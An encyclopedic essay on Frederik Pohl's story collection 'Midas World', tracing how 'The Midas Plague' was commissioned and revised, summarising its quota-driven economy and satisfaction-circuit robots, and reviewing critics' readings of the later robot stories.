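# Frederik Pohl's Midas World and its robots of compulsory abundance

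## How the book was made and the world it describes

*Midas World* (St. Martin's Press, 1983) is a book of seven linked science fiction stories by the American writer Frederik Pohl (1919–2013). The stories share a future in which nuclear fusion has made energy almost free and robots do most of the work. Factories make goods faster than people can use them. In "The Midas Plague", the best known of the stories, the government responds by giving each household a minimum quota of goods to consume, with higher quotas for poorer households. The poor live in mansions full of cars, furniture and food that they must by law use up, while the rich have small houses, few possessions and time to themselves. According to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018), people at the top can live in one room, perhaps without a car, while the low-ranking hero goes to work one day a week because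 consuming takes up the rest.

The title refers to the king in Greek legend who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found that his food did too. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend and value, often cite the legend because Midas got exactly what he asked for. Pohl's robots present a similar problem, since they work properly and bear nobody any malice, yet the people they supply are miserable.

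### Pohl, Gold and an idea nobody wanted

After the Second World War, Pohl took a job as an advertising copywriter, partly, according to *Consumerism Run Amok* (2022), as research for a novel. He wrote the novel with his friend C. M. Kornbluth. The magazine *Galaxy* serialized it in 1952, and it came out as a book, *The Space Merchants*, the following year. In *The Ideas In Science Fiction*, a lecture from the 1970s, Pohl said its thesis was that by about the end of the century, advertising would determine essentially everything people did, in private and in government, "nearly all instead of the 90% or so that's true today".

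The same lecture contains a fair description of how he worked. A writer of this kind of satire picks a trend in contemporary society and follows it to its logical end, where it becomes a disaster. Pohl called such stories cautionary and denied that they were predictions. He thought the hard part was surrounding the disaster with enough convincing detail for a reader to accept it.

M. J. Ryder traces the marketing theory and psychology in Pohl's fiction to his copywriting job, in a 2020 article quoted in Economic Science Fiction's *Pohl, Frederik. 'The Midas Plague'* (2016, since updated). Ryder groups "The Midas Plague" with *The Space Merchants* for that reason. But advertisers in the novel have to persuade people to buy, while in "The Midas Plague" the law requires people to consume. The one freedom left, as Ryder puts it, is the freedom not to consume, which only the very rich enjoy.

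Pohl also knew *Galaxy* well. He had been a literary agent, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Pohl, Frederik* records that he assisted the magazine's editor, Horace Gold, while writing a good deal for it. He later took over Gold's job, from late 1961 to mid-1969. Gold proposed "The Midas Plague".

There are two accounts of how that happened, and the earlier is Pohl's own. In an afterword dated 1974, published in *The Best of Frederik Pohl* (Pohl 1975), he wrote that Gold had asked him for a story about a world whose problem was over-production rather than under-production. Pohl refused, saying he did not believe for a second that such a world could exist. The other writers Gold asked refused too, and Pohl thought Gold must have tried every regular contributor to the magazine. Gold kept asking for about a year, until Pohl noticed that his "subconscious had been tinkering with the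 idea" and realised he could write the story after all.

Barry N. Malzberg, a critic and novelist, gave a rougher version, which he also credits to Pohl, in his introduction to a 2011 e-book edition of the story (the text is in the catalogue of OverDrive, an e-book lending service). In this version, everyone tells Gold that the idea isn't credible at all, Gold browbeats Pohl into trying it, and Pohl decides that delivering something will be less trouble than continuing to resist. Malzberg writes that the story's success astonished Pohl, who could never decide whether it proved that Gold was unreasonable or a genius.

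The accounts differ on whether Gold bullied Pohl or merely wore him down and, more importantly, on what Gold contributed. Malzberg credits him with the whole premise, including the rule that the richer you are, the less you have to consume. Pohl's afterword credits him only with the over-production. If Pohl's version is right, the reversal of rich and poor, the story's best-remembered feature, probably emerged during the year when Pohl was trying "permutations and complications" on the idea. Pohl's account deserves more weight because he was there and wrote nearly four decades before Malzberg, but he was recalling a conversation some twenty years old and may have shortened what Gold said.

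In his memoir, *The Way the Future Was* (1978), Pohl counted "The Midas Plague" as one of only two of his stories that began with another person's suggestion. He added that it chagrined him to like the pair better than most of his others. The Sinister Science, a blog on the science fiction of the period, quotes the remark.

All the accounts agree that Pohl began from a premise he thought impossible, which is a reason to be wary of reading the story as a forecast or judging it as one. He set out to make an absurd economy coherent for the length of a novelette. The story appeared in *Galaxy* in April 1954 and was his first solo work there.

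### The fix-up of 1983

Science fiction has a word for books like *Midas World*. A fix-up is a book that an author assembles from stories that first appeared separately, joining them by revision or with new linking material. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction classes *Midas World* as one. St. Martin's Press put the word "novel" on the cover of the 276-page first edition, but Author Wars' *Midas World*, a bibliographical entry, files the book as a collection, since the stories have separate copyrights and all but one had already been in print. The contents, in book order, are these:

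| | Story | First appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The Fire-Bringer" | New in the book, 1983 |
| 2 | "The Midas Plague" | *Galaxy*, April 1954 |
| 3 | "The Servant of the People" | *Analog*, February 1983, as "Servant of the People" |
| 4 | "The Man Who Ate the World" | *Galaxy*, 1956 |
| 5 | "The Farmer on the Dole" | *Omni*, 1982 |
| 6 | "The Lord of the Skies" | *Amazing*, July 1983 |
| 7 | "The New Neighbors" | *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, May 1983 |

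Sources disagree on whether the third story dates from 1982 or 1983. The critic David Langford gives 1982 in his 1985 review, online as Ansible's *Midas World*, and so does Author Wars' *The Servant of the People*, the entry for the story under its book title. The evidence for the magazine version points to 1983. The index compiled by Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, places the story in the February 1983 *Analog*, and a collector's catalogue entry for that issue also lists it. Author Wars' *Servant of the People* adds a Hugo nomination in 1984, which fits publication in 1983, since the Hugo awards normally honour work from the year before.

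The confusion may have arisen because American magazines usually went on sale well before their cover dates. The collector noted having read this one, dated February 1983, on 28 December 1982, so a 1982 copyright date on the story would not be strange.

The dates also suggest that Pohl wrote the four later stories with the book already in mind and sold them to magazines first, which is not quite what "fix-up" implies. Kirkus Reviews gives the book's release date as 29 July 1983, and the jacket has a copyright date of 1982. Three of the stories reached the magazines in the six months before the release, and a fourth not long before that. Only the two stories from the 1950s were older work that he reused. Pohl was 34 when "The Midas Plague" appeared and 63 when he built a future history around it.

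Pohl left the 1954 story mostly alone, and Langford describes it as "revised a little for the 80s". The hero, the ration stamps and the ending are the same in both versions. The larger change is in what comes before the story.

### "The Fire-Bringer"

The short opening piece is about Amalfi Amadeus, an eccentric genius who perfects the fusion reactor. Fusion, the process that powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The fuel has to be a plasma, an electrically charged gas, so hot that no ordinary vessel can hold it. Amadeus traps it in a cup of monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole instead of the two found in every known magnet. In *Midas World by Frederik Pohl*, Delaney (2019) describes the resulting power source as safe, abundant and inexhaustible.

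Amadeus expects his invention to bring universal peace. He reasons that people compete because things are scarce, so ending scarcity will end both the competition and the fighting. Powerful corporations then take control of the invention, run it for profit and encourage senseless consumption, which does great damage to the natural world. Lawyers deprive Amadeus of full credit for the process, and the public soon forgets him. The title presumably alludes to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for humankind and also suffered for it.

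Gold originally took the glut for granted and asked what living in it would be like. Readers of the 1954 magazine could accept the over-production as a premise and enjoy the consequences. The book gives the over-production a history, in which one person meant well and someone else got hold of the machine.

Read alone, "The Midas Plague" suggests that abundance itself is the trouble, and that a society able to make too much will end up overwhelmed by it. When "The Fire-Bringer" comes first, the trouble starts earlier, when Amadeus has provided the plenty but has no say in who directs it or for what purpose. His reactor works perfectly, but he wanted peace, and he had assumed that energy would bring it without anyone having to arrange it.

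The two pieces don't quite fit together. The villains of the first are companies looking for profit, while in the second the poor are hounded by a government office, the Ration Board, which sets consumption quotas and checks that people meet them. Companies often make money by selling people more than they need, but profit is not an obvious motive for forcing goods on people who would pay to be rid of them. A reader can imagine how one situation led to the other, with firms needing to keep their factories running and the state coming to depend on the firms. Still, the corporate takeover explains the waste better than it explains why the law makes people consume.

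"The Fire-Bringer" matters more to the later stories. By the time of "The Lord of the Skies", heat from fusion has ravaged the Earth, a problem that does not trouble the hero of "The Midas Plague". Amadeus returns at the end of the book, in "The New Neighbors", when a robot archaeologist digs up lost notes showing that he had lost his faith in humanity.

### Reprints and adaptations

"The Midas Plague" has often been reprinted outside *Midas World*. Pohl reckoned in the 1974 afterword that it was about the most widely republished of his shorter works, and the list in Author Wars' *The Midas Plague* supports this. Martin Greenberg included it in *All About the Future* in 1955, the year after it appeared. Kingsley Amis and Robert Conquest chose it for *Spectrum* (1961), and Ben Bova for the second volume of *The Science Fiction Hall of Fame* (1973). It也 appeared in a 1990 *Mammoth Book* of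 short novels from the 1950s. Pohl himself reprinted it in *Nightmare Age* (1970), an anthology in which "the curse of want gives way to the curse of plenty", as he put it in a line quoted in Willis's *The Midas Plague by Frederik Pohl*.

Pohl mentions economics texts and sociology courses that used "The Midas Plague". He also recalls a lecture by the economist Robert Theobald on a possible alternative economic future. Pohl had initially refused the commission for the story because he thought no such world could exist, and it took him twenty minutes to realize that Theobald was telling that same story.

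The BBC has adapted the story twice. The television version was in the first series of *Out of the Unknown*, an anthology programme for adults whose producer, Irene Shubik, valued science fiction as parable, according to BFI's *Out of the Unknown*. Troy Kennedy Martin wrote the script and Peter Sasdy directed, according to Archive TV Musings' *Out of the Unknown* (2014), and Graham Stark played the lead. A film-database entry for *The Midas Plague* gives the broadcast date as 20 December 1965 and the running time as 62 minutes. Kennedy Martin changed the names of Pohl's central couple from Morey and Cherry Fry to Morrey and Edwina Anderson.

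BBC Radio 4 broadcast its version on 4 September 1991. Mark Power wrote the adaptation, which ran for about 44 minutes, and Alec Reid directed it. It was one of a season of eight plays that also included *Brave New World* and "Flowers for Algernon", as OTRR's *The Shape of Things to Come* shows. Power restored the couple's surname. Although *Midas World*, with its inventor, corporations and voting robots, had been out for eight years, the BBC adapted the 1954 novelette.

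## "The Midas Plague": a law that makes the poor consume

"The Midas Plague" begins with the wedding of Morey Fry, who is poor, and Cherry, whose family is rich. Morey provides twenty-eight limousines, twenty of them full of the caterer's robots, and a fifteen-piece orchestra for the ballroom of his country home. Cherry's parents arrive in severe, probably rented clothes and drive away in a tiny runabout, worrying about their daughter. Pohl describes all this as though it were normal, then explains the rules behind it in some detail.

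### Quotas, stamps and worn-out trousers

Nuclear power, ocean mining, synthetic food and above all robots have given this society factories that could supply a dozen worlds. Pohl compares the economy to a pipeline in which whatever pours in at one end has to drain out at the other, so the public must consume everything the factories make. Making less is apparently not an option. One character says, while drunk, that slowing production down would mean dying.

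The National Ration Board counts each household's quota in points and divides it into categories, so nobody can make up for unworn clothes by eating more. The Frys shop from a list. When Cherry balks at a diamond pendant, Morey talks her into a ruby bracelet worth the same number of points. A robot cashier stamps their ration book, and they hand in the stamps every month to prove they have met the quota.

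Morey's ration stamps certify that he has used something up, whereas the wartime stamps that many of Pohl's first readers would have remembered allowed people to buy scarce goods. In a bar, whoever puts the round on his own ration book gets the credit for everybody's drinking, so it is polite to let the other man use his. A forger offers Morey six fake stamps for one real one.

Morey designs gambling machines, and his newest, the K-50 Spin-a-Game, takes stamps as stakes. Over time it returns eight points for every ten staked. A player who loses a ten-point stamp loses the proof of having eaten, say, three six-course meals, and must consume that much again. On average, every ten points staked create two points of new consumption. The machine also gives the player a pellet of gum, win or lose, which is one more thing to use up. A man from the Board likes the gum so much that he takes the plans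 away with him.

The Board checks what people claim to have consumed. Inspectors glance at every ration book and put some through X-rays and chemical tests. They also examine the goods that households send back as worn out. Early in the story, Morey gets a letter refusing him credit for a long list of items from August because they were "insufficiently worn". It also adds 435 points to his current quota, at least 350 of them in textiles and home furnishings. He is indignant about the hiking slacks, which he had worn for three whole days and part of a fourth.

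A household that falls short one month has a harder time the next. This works like a debt trap, except that the household owes consumption instead of money. Walter Bigelow, whom Morey meets in a bar, says that his family eats and plays "like crazy" and still ends every month a little behind in something. The Board then sends a warning and a couple of hundred penalty points, which leave the Bigelows worse off.

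The Board also complains to employers. Morey's boss, Wainwright, confronts him for meeting only 51 per cent of his quota for textiles, 67 per cent for food and 30 per cent for amusements. The penalty beyond such warnings is demotion, which means a larger quota.

### Why the rich own less

In Pohl's story, homes get smaller as rank rises. A young man at Grade Three lives in forty-two rooms. Morey starts the story at Class Four Minor, with twenty-six rooms, five cars and nine robots, and promotion to Class Five reduces his home to fifteen rooms with a single bedroom. Cherry's father, Judge Elon, is a Class Eight, and she grew up in a five-room cottage, where she spent her evenings hoeing the garden or playing cards for matchsticks.

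People with fewer rooms are allowed more paid work. Morey works one day a week and spends four of the other six consuming nonstop. At Class Five he may work two days. The judge works five days and once worked six, until his doctor warned him against overdoing pleasures.

Nobody in the story explains why higher status means consuming less, but it follows from the glut. Factory goods can't mark distinction when everybody has too many of them. Time, empty space and interesting work are still scarce, because consuming takes them up. People earn promotion through diligent consuming, merit at work or both, so the Board rewards heavy consumption by letting people consume less. Its officials must therefore know that people don't want what they are getting.

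Much of the comedy comes from snobbery about bareness. Wainwright's bare desk and office the size of a phone booth make Morey sick with envy. A cheap bar called Uncle Piggotty's uses elaborate synthetics to imitate plain wood and burlap. As generous wedding presents, Cherry's parents promise to *accept* a car, a birdbath and a set of living-room furniture. When the Grade Three youth steals a Mondrian from a museum to impress a girl, Morey can't understand why there would be a law against it, and compares such a law to one against breathing.

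### A marriage on double rations

Cherry can't keep up. The couple have opera tickets they haven't used and a reservation at the club, and Wainwright has noticed that they missed the circus. Cherry has worn the clothes, played the games and eaten until she is getting fat. In their first serious quarrel, she wails that she is tired of being poor.

Morey resolves to consume for two and starts with an enormous breakfast. Cherry adores him for it, but the same day she tries to help by trading two weeks' worth of real stamps to the forger at four fakes for one, though Morey had turned down six. He explains the consequences, his voice rising, and then storms out. They will have to replace the real stamps, which means double rations for about two weeks. They dare not mix more than one or two fakes with every dozen genuine stamps, so the fakes will expire before they can use half of them.

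Morey has also been to his psychiatrists that day. Group therapy means one patient with eleven analysts, including four Freudians, two Jungians and a shock therapist. Morey hopes to be rich enough one day to have only one analyst. They make him act out the Christmas when he was fourteen and his parents, who had promised him a puppy, gave him a robot companion instead. The robot, Henry, still works for him. Morey remembers, after thirteen years, that he hates robots.

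Morey has been seeing this group for four years, and Pohl presents the treatment as a normal part of life, not as a special cure for people who under-consume. But the analysts also protect the quota system. Semmelweiss, the sharpest of them, later tells Morey that psychiatrists can't risk doing their work too well. A man with no inhibitions might burn down his house or tip his food into the river, and if everyone did so, society as they know it would end. Semmelweiss considers failure to consume the most important anti-social phenomenon.

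Morey's robots have already been at work for weeks when Semmelweiss makes that remark, and Morey protests that the Board has just commended him. Ryder's article *Lessons from science fiction* (2020) reverses the order, treating the remark as part of an early attempt to cure Morey and having him turn to his robots after the cure fails. This makes the scheme a considered decision, but in the story Morey comes up with it while very drunk and then forgets it.

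### What Morey told the robots

After the quarrel about the stamps, Morey walks for hours and gets hungry for the first time in a dozen years. He eats in a restaurant without his ration book and forgoes credit for the meal. He runs into the forger, who steers him to Uncle Piggotty's, where his colleague Howland is drinking with Tanaquil Bigelow. Her husband Walter soon joins them.

The Bigelows belong to an anti-robot group and have a theory of "twoness", that everything comes in opposed pairs. Walter recites a long bad poem about it. Tanaquil tells Morey that people have become the slaves of their robots and that three-quarters of the country has had a nervous breakdown in the past five years and four months. When he begs her to say simply what is wrong with the world, she answers that too many robots make too much of everything. Morey wants to get rid of the robots, but she objects that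 nobody would eat. After several more drinks he remembers almost nothing.

Over the next few weeks the Frys get well ahead of their quotas. Morey assumes Cherry has been making a heroic effort, and she is hurt when he thanks her. The Board promotes him. Then one evening he asks for a Manhattan and Henry tells him the vermouth has run out, which has never happened before.

Morey goes down to the robots' quarters, where people have no reason to go. The butler, in Morey's own golfing clothes, is hitting balls against a wall until they wear out. Maids walk up and down in Cherry's best dresses, and the cooks prepare vast meals. Henry says they are doing what Morey told them to. Morey had also told Henry not to mention it to a living soul.

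Morey believes he has committed waste and is horrified, but he lets it go on. After Henry wears through the knee of a dress suit, Morey worries mainly about making the wear look human. The Board disallows nothing in its next survey of his discards. A news service interviews him for its "Consumers of Distinction" page, and he attributes his success to hard work. To keep the story plausible, he and Cherry then have to spend grim sessions on exercise machines, as if they were working off food that they haven't actually eaten.

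Morey, pleased with himself and drinking again, tells the Bigelows about his method. They want to spread it through their Brotherhood of Freemen, which has eighteen members in that part of town, and use it to bring down the Board. This alarms Morey more than the waste did, and he goes straight to his father-in-law, a judge, to confess. The judge consults his robot law clerk and reports that there is no precedent, no law against it and therefore no crime. He still expects the Board to demote Morey for anti-social behaviour and send him for "reconditioning".

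Morey turns himself in the next morning, and an official named Newman laughs at him. A central machine called Master Control directs the robots by radio, since they have no brains of their own, and it reports what it learns about their activities to the Board. Newman's colleagues have had a team watching Morey since the first reports came in, and headquarters has already adopted a tentative national programme based on his scheme, which makes him a hero. Henry technically obeyed Morey's order not to tell a living soul, because Master Control is a machine.

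### Satisfaction circuits

In Washington, officials show Morey a room full of robots plodding about to wear out a shipment of shoes. They proudly call it a closed cycle because the materials can go back to the factories, with only some power and labour lost. These robots have no satisfaction circuits, so they wear out the shoes without wanting them, and the Board accepts this.

Morey objects, asking what is in it for the robots, and one of the most important men in the country doesn't understand the question. Morey adds that if the aim is only to use things up, ordinary wear-and-tear machines would do. Somebody points out, with a hint of a threat, that Morey had been doing this himself. Morey quickly denies it and says he had built satisfaction circuits into his robots. Such a circuit makes a robot want a certain kind of goods and enjoy using them up, and an engineer can adjust how strongly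 the robot wants them.

A Board official calls this nonsense, but the technical men are thrilled. One cries that it "takes care of every possible moral, legal and psychological argument". He means the argument about waste, that a robot walking around in shoes for no reason is destroying them. If the robot wants the shoes, it can pass for a customer.

Critics have described this scene differently. In his review on Ansible, Langford says the Ration Board requires the circuits so that robot consumption won't be mere waste. He is right about the purpose, but in the text that Pohl reprinted in 1975, nobody at the Board asks for them. Langford was reviewing the 1983 version, and the scene may have changed. Ryder correctly credits Morey with both the question and the circuits, but places them at home, soon after Morey finds the butler playing golf.

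But Pohl never shows Morey installing anything at home. The butler's face is expressionless, and the household robots carry out their new chores "politely and emotionlessly". The circuits first come up when Morey is in danger and needs an excuse. Pohl probably thought of them late and didn't go back to add earlier hints of them, though a suspicious reader could conclude that Morey invents them on the spot and then has to build them.

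Morey proves the idea in a hat factory. At the end of the day he adjusts the robots' circuits, and they start trying on the hats they made and squabbling over them. They also make hats faster and better, because they get to keep them. When a man from the Board objects that civilization can't live by hats alone, Morey changes the setting and the same robots fight over gloves.

Robots that enjoy owning goods work harder and so produce more goods. An engineer then adjusts the robots to want the additional goods, which gives them a reason to work harder again. This raises output instead of reducing the glut, and the scheme depends on somebody continually matching the robots' cravings to whatever the factories have too much of. Pohl's narrator announces that the laws of supply and demand have been repealed, which is a fair description if an engineer can set demand directly.

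Ryder borrows an idea from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari and argues that the robots desire their own repression. That fits the robots in the hat factory much better than it fits Morey and Cherry, who never wanted what the Board sent them. The robots don't force anybody to do anything, although Tanaquil calls people their slaves. The quotas, penalty points and demotions all come from an office run by people. Even the reports that pass through Master Control matter only because of what the Board chooses to do with them. By the end the robots want the goods more than anyone else does, because people have set them to want them.

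The quotas also survive. Morey comes home a Class Eight and explains that robots will now consume each class's share. The narrator says the Board has dissolved itself, although Morey says he now works for it as a consultant. Each household will receive a robot duplicate of every family member. The Frys have already received three. The third is less than two feet high, which is how Morey learns that Cherry is pregnant.

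### "Why doesn't he flush the stuff down the drain?"

Damon Knight, a science fiction writer and critic, asked that question in *Infinity Science Fiction* in October 1957. He was probably reviewing a Pohl collection containing the story, which Author Wars lists as published that year. *The Sinister Science* (2021) quotes his review at length. Knight thought the story good for one laugh, or possibly two. He complained that the question about the drain comes up several times and that Pohl changes the subject each time. He also complained that the obvious solution, using the robots, arrives thirty pages too late and that everyone then hails it as revolutionary.

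Knight is half right about the drain. Inspectors would catch anyone who threw away unworn trousers, but they couldn't tell whether a dinner had been eaten or flushed away. A taboo stops people from flushing food, and Pohl establishes it with some care. When Morey hints at pouring a liquor ration down the drain, the normally genial judge frowns and says he doesn't find it amusing. In the shower, Morey lets most of his bath scents wash away, but he has an excuse ready in case the Board accuses him of waste. Semmelweiss's lecture shows that psychiatrists deliberately keep people inhibited about it.

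That explains Morey's behaviour, but not why a society with far too much of everything would teach its members to dread waste. Semmelweiss says that mass waste would end society as they know it. No doubt it would, but most of the people we meet in that society are miserable.

The late arrival of the robots is harder to defend. Langford also objects to it in his review, asking "Why now and not before?", and he finds the ending implausible even in the story's own terms. Morey's delay makes sense, since he needed to be drunk before he could think of something so shameful, and people don't visit the robots' quarters. The Board has no such excuse, because it employs engineers, gets reports on what robots are doing, and takes up Morey's plan without any visible qualms about waste. If the taboo was strong enough to keep all these people from thinking of the idea for years, someone should have been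 shocked by it. The only explanation an official offers is that they had been too close to the problem to see it.

The blog The Sinister Science is harsher and argues that Pohl's future works only if most of the people in it are idiots. It speculates that Pohl, a former member of the Young Communist League, had lost faith in ordinary people's ability to understand their society or want to change it. The story offers some evidence against this. Morey and his neighbours put up with the system because it rewards them for conforming and treats their doubts as symptoms. Plenty of them still resist by rioting, forging stamps or, in one neighbour's case, setting fire to the house.

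Langford himself offers the best defence of the story, arguing that a daft premise can work if the writer neither jeers at it nor hides it, but follows its logic seriously. Lester del Rey's introduction to the 1975 collection similarly praised Pohl for taking one trend further than other writers would dare and then justifying it with the details of the society. Del Rey was a close friend of Pohl's, so his praise calls for some caution, but the Black Gate reviewer also thought Pohl made the story work, despite not finding it completely logical.

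On that view it doesn't matter whether a government would ever pass such a law. Pohl only has to follow his own rules, and for most of the story he does so very well. The gambling machine, the etiquette of buying drinks and the judge's wedding presents all follow from the quota system, and a reader could almost have predicted them. The Board's failure to think of robots is a lapse on Pohl's part by the same standard. Knight found the main story dull but loved the drunken evenings, with their mock poetry and politics, and thought them better than the story deserved.

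## The later stories: what the robots do next

By the end of "The Midas Plague", Morey Fry's satisfaction circuits have made robots want whatever the factories overproduce. In the 1980s, Pohl returned to the question of what else they might want. In his review on Ansible, Langford treats the robots' later rise as the logical development of the circuits. They have the vote in the story that follows "The Midas Plague". The robots become more like people and are no longer outright slaves, though they remain second-class citizens.

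### "The Servant of the People"

Congressman Fiorello O'Hare has served more than twenty terms, or over forty years, and is running again. Steve (2023), in *SF Stories I'm Reading*, a post on the Mystery File blog, says O'Hare still enjoys meeting people, kissing babies and eating in greasy diners, although campaigning is getting harder. O'Hare is proudest of having helped robots get the vote. Delaney calls the measure the Robot Equal Rights Amendment and adds that robots now outnumber people. O'Hare's opponent this time, Mayor Thom, is a robot.

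Thom campaigns well. According to Ira (2026), a reviewer on Goodreads, Thom argues that electing him would free more people to enjoy life without the burden of politics. Only advanced robots can vote, and Thom wants simpler ones to each have a fraction of a vote. He also brings up O'Hare's poor health, and during their debate O'Hare realises how badly he has underestimated Thom.

Robots in this future exist to serve people and spare them drudgery and pain, so many of them back Thom. They feel that O'Hare, who is old and unwell, deserves a rest from a job nobody really needs him to do. They mean well, but they have overlooked how much he loves the job, and they would be taking away his paid work, which has been a luxury since Morey's day.

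O'Hare's wife corrects the robots, telling them that losing would do him serious psychological harm. Thom withdraws from the race after learning that O'Hare would be heartbroken and might have a nervous collapse. According to SFcrowsnest's *Midas World by Frederick Pohl* (2021), however, the incumbent is himself a robot, and any robot who opposes him backs down to spare his feelings. This appears to be a mistake, since the other accounts agree that O'Hare is human, but the motive for backing down is the same.

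Langford calls the twist Asimovian. Isaac Asimov's robots have built-in laws, and the first forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. His plots often depend on a robot applying the laws in an unexpected way. Langford distinguishes Pohl's robots as reasonable as well as logical. They are mistaken about what hurts O'Hare, and they change course when somebody who knows him explains the mistake. Morey had no such option with the Ration Board, which measured the wear on his trousers regardless of whether he wanted them.

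O'Hare wins his seat, and the robots can feel they have served him properly. The voters may have preferred Thom, but they lose the choice because the robots are too polite to upset O'Hare by defeating him.

Steve admires the story but can't believe that the United States would pass such a law, especially one that covers newly built robots. The objection is fair, since a factory owner could manufacture a majority, and Thom's fractional votes would make even cheap machines worth building for that purpose. The story stays gentle only because its robots don't want to use their numbers against anybody. Langford found the story almost too underplayed.

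### "The Man Who Ate the World"

Sonny Trumie's robots show no such judgement about what is good for him. He grows up before Morey's reform, raised mostly by robots, in a family so poor that it has to consume all the time. At twelve he has lifelike robots to play with, unlimited toys and plenty of fattening food, and he is always unhappy.

Sonny wants his teddy bear. In a passage that Ryder quotes, his parents have taken it away, telling him that he is "a big boy now" and has to help the family. Presumably the bear is a problem because a child can love the same one for years without wearing it out or asking for another. Morey never got his puppy either. Sonny ends up weighing four hundred pounds and commanding North Guardian Island.

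By then hardly anyone else lives like this. Kirkus Reviews (1983) describes Trumie as a poor consumer whom the robot plan left out. The quota has gone, but he learned to meet it too well to stop. According to Jung in *GMRC Review*, he keeps going by building robots to produce robots that destroy robots, and then the cycle begins again. This resembles the Board's roomful of shoe-wearing machines, but on a much larger scale and run by one unhappy man.

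The robots began as companions and toys, and they act on Trumie's compulsion because he tells them to. Nobody gains, including Trumie. His demands strain the whole area's supplies, and in Delaney's account he starts a revolution with an army of robot toys. The authorities send a team that includes a psychologist, Roger Garrick.

Delaney and Ryder disagree about how the team calms Trumie. In Delaney's summary, he gets his little sister's teddy bear, the one thing he couldn't have as a child. In Ryder's, a team member dresses up as a giant teddy bear and confronts Trumie, who falls asleep in its arms. Ryder's version is probably more reliable, since he discusses the story at length and quotes from it. Jung calls the cure a cop-out that rests on archaic Freudian psychology. Ryder suspects that Pohl didn't believe in it either, and that he used the absurd costume to mock the solution along with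 the problem.

The critic Roger Luckhurst, whom Ryder quotes, links Trumie's compulsion directly to the "traumatic changes in capitalism wrought by mechanization". Ryder puts more weight on the parents, who in effect programmed their son and gave him no affection. Other people in the story lived through the same mechanization without developing such a compulsion, which supports Ryder's reading. But the Trumies trained Sonny that way because the law required the family to consume, so the changes Luckhurst describes are still a cause, though a more distant one.

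The bear cures only Trumie. Robots that will build and destroy one another on a disturbed man's orders would presumably do the same for another such man. Pohl wrote the story in 1956, long before he imagined robots like Thom, who would surely have noticed that something was wrong.

### "The Farmer on the Dole"

Zeb is a robot who grows soybeans and talks like a farmhand in an old film, grumbling to himself about humidity that never turns into rain. He loses his place when, in one account, his owner falls on hard times and sells the farm or, according to SFcrowsnest, the owners leave for the stars. The underlying cause, according to Ira, is that most people have moved into space and the Earth no longer needs to grow so much food.

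Zeb goes to Chicago, where the robots' equivalent of a job centre reprograms him as a mugger. He also gets a literary critic's vocabulary, and soon asks whether "the formalisms of textual grammar" suit his new career. The official who installed it says, a little defensively, that "somebody has to use them up".

The job centre follows the Ration Board's reasoning by using Zeb, a redundant robot, to absorb a surplus. It goes further than Morey's engineers, who adjusted robots to want surplus hats, because it gives Zeb a surplus personality, or at least a surplus literary critic's vocabulary.

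The few people left on Earth want Chicago to go on feeling like a city, so robots fill the streets and play the parts that people used to play, including muggers. Zeb, one of these muggers, robs other robots. One Goodreads reader lists among the book's lessons that robot muggers will assault students at the Illinois Institute of Technology and spend the proceeds on McDonald's hamburgers. The human residents get the atmosphere of a dangerous city with very little of the danger, because the law forbids robot muggers to touch them.

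Zeb breaks that rule twice, both times by accident, and gets into trouble with the law. He becomes more and more alienated, falls in with other discontented robots, and ends up leading a march for robot liberation.

Zeb's revolt gives the system another role for him, even though it looks like a machine has at last stopped doing what people designed it to do. Delaney says that Zeb finally becomes a "professional labor agitator", and Langford says that his rebellion helps to reveal his "true niche". A convincing city has protesters as well as muggers, and Zeb is better at protest.

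Langford first took this for a standard, over-neat ending like that of "The Midas Plague", then decided that it follows entirely from the way this Chicago works. He adds that it conceals a second, darker twist, which he doesn't give away. The twist may be that Zeb's complaints are true. The city treats robots as disposable, so he has good reason to march, but once marching is a job, the people he is protesting against can enjoy the march as local colour. Zeb gets work that suits him, but the robots behind him may get nothing.

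Langford and SFcrowsnest single out this story. Langford thinks its incidental invention is as good as anything Pohl wrote, and SFcrowsnest praises the way Zeb remains an individual the reader can follow while other people keep adding to his mind. The story was nominated for best novelette in the Locus poll, according to Author Wars' *Farmer on the Dole*.

### "The Lord of the Skies"

The people who left Zeb's farm behind now live in luxury homes in orbit. They visit one another by spacecraft and spend most of their time consuming, which their grandparents had to do by law. Michael Pellica-Perkins, one of the idlest, hunts "Noymen" for sport. These are von Neumann machines, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could in principle build copies of itself. People made them to collect raw materials from around the solar system, such as iron and tritium,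 a form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel. Michael shoots at them as they straggle home with their cargoes.

The habitats run on energy from Earth. Robots on the ground work at full capacity to produce it, and orbiting stations relay it. The heat has already ruined the planet, and Kirkus Reviews notes that Earth has gone back to burning coal and wood while it exports power to the colonies.

Langford thinks this even less plausible than the original glut, and it is hard to defend as engineering. Sunlight in high orbit is stronger than on the ground and almost constant, so a space habitat should be one of the last places to need power from Earth. Erik, another Goodreads reviewer, asks why nobody put the fusion reactors on the Moon and beamed the energy from there. Pohl needed the reactors on Earth so that one group of people could have the power while living out of sight of the damage.

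Michael has an accident while hunting, and a shuttle takes him down to Earth, where he meets his brother Rodney. Rodney and Ann, Michael's former wife, plan to destroy the stations that relay the energy. A robot called Gideon shows Michael a presentation Rodney has prepared on how the habitats are harming the planet, and Michael agrees to help.

Once they are in space, he seizes control and sends Rodney and Ann on an interstellar flight from which they can never threaten the supply again. In Delaney's reading, he was only pretending to join them, and he means to go on enjoying himself until the system collapses.

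Michael does harm knowingly, after seeing the ruined Earth and hearing the whole argument. Pohl's other characters mostly do harm by mistake. The robots misjudge O'Hare, and Trumie can't help himself. In Michael's case the robots are producing energy exactly as their owners intended, so better machines would not help. He and everyone else in orbit get some more years of parties, though the others don't know what he did, and the robots on Earth get only more work.

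Delaney reads the story as an example of a favourite science fiction theme, that technology can undermine human morality. That may be too kind to Michael. Cheap energy made his life possible and kept the harm out of sight, but he makes his choice after a robot has shown him that harm. Langford sums up the ending as "Black, black" and calls Michael despicable.

### "The New Neighbors"

The last story returns to Chicago, where toxic air has driven out almost all the people and robots occupy about 95 per cent of the city. The robots no longer bother to behave as humans would like. They play their radios at ear-splitting volume and leave rubbish lying about for weeks, since they can switch off their sense of smell.

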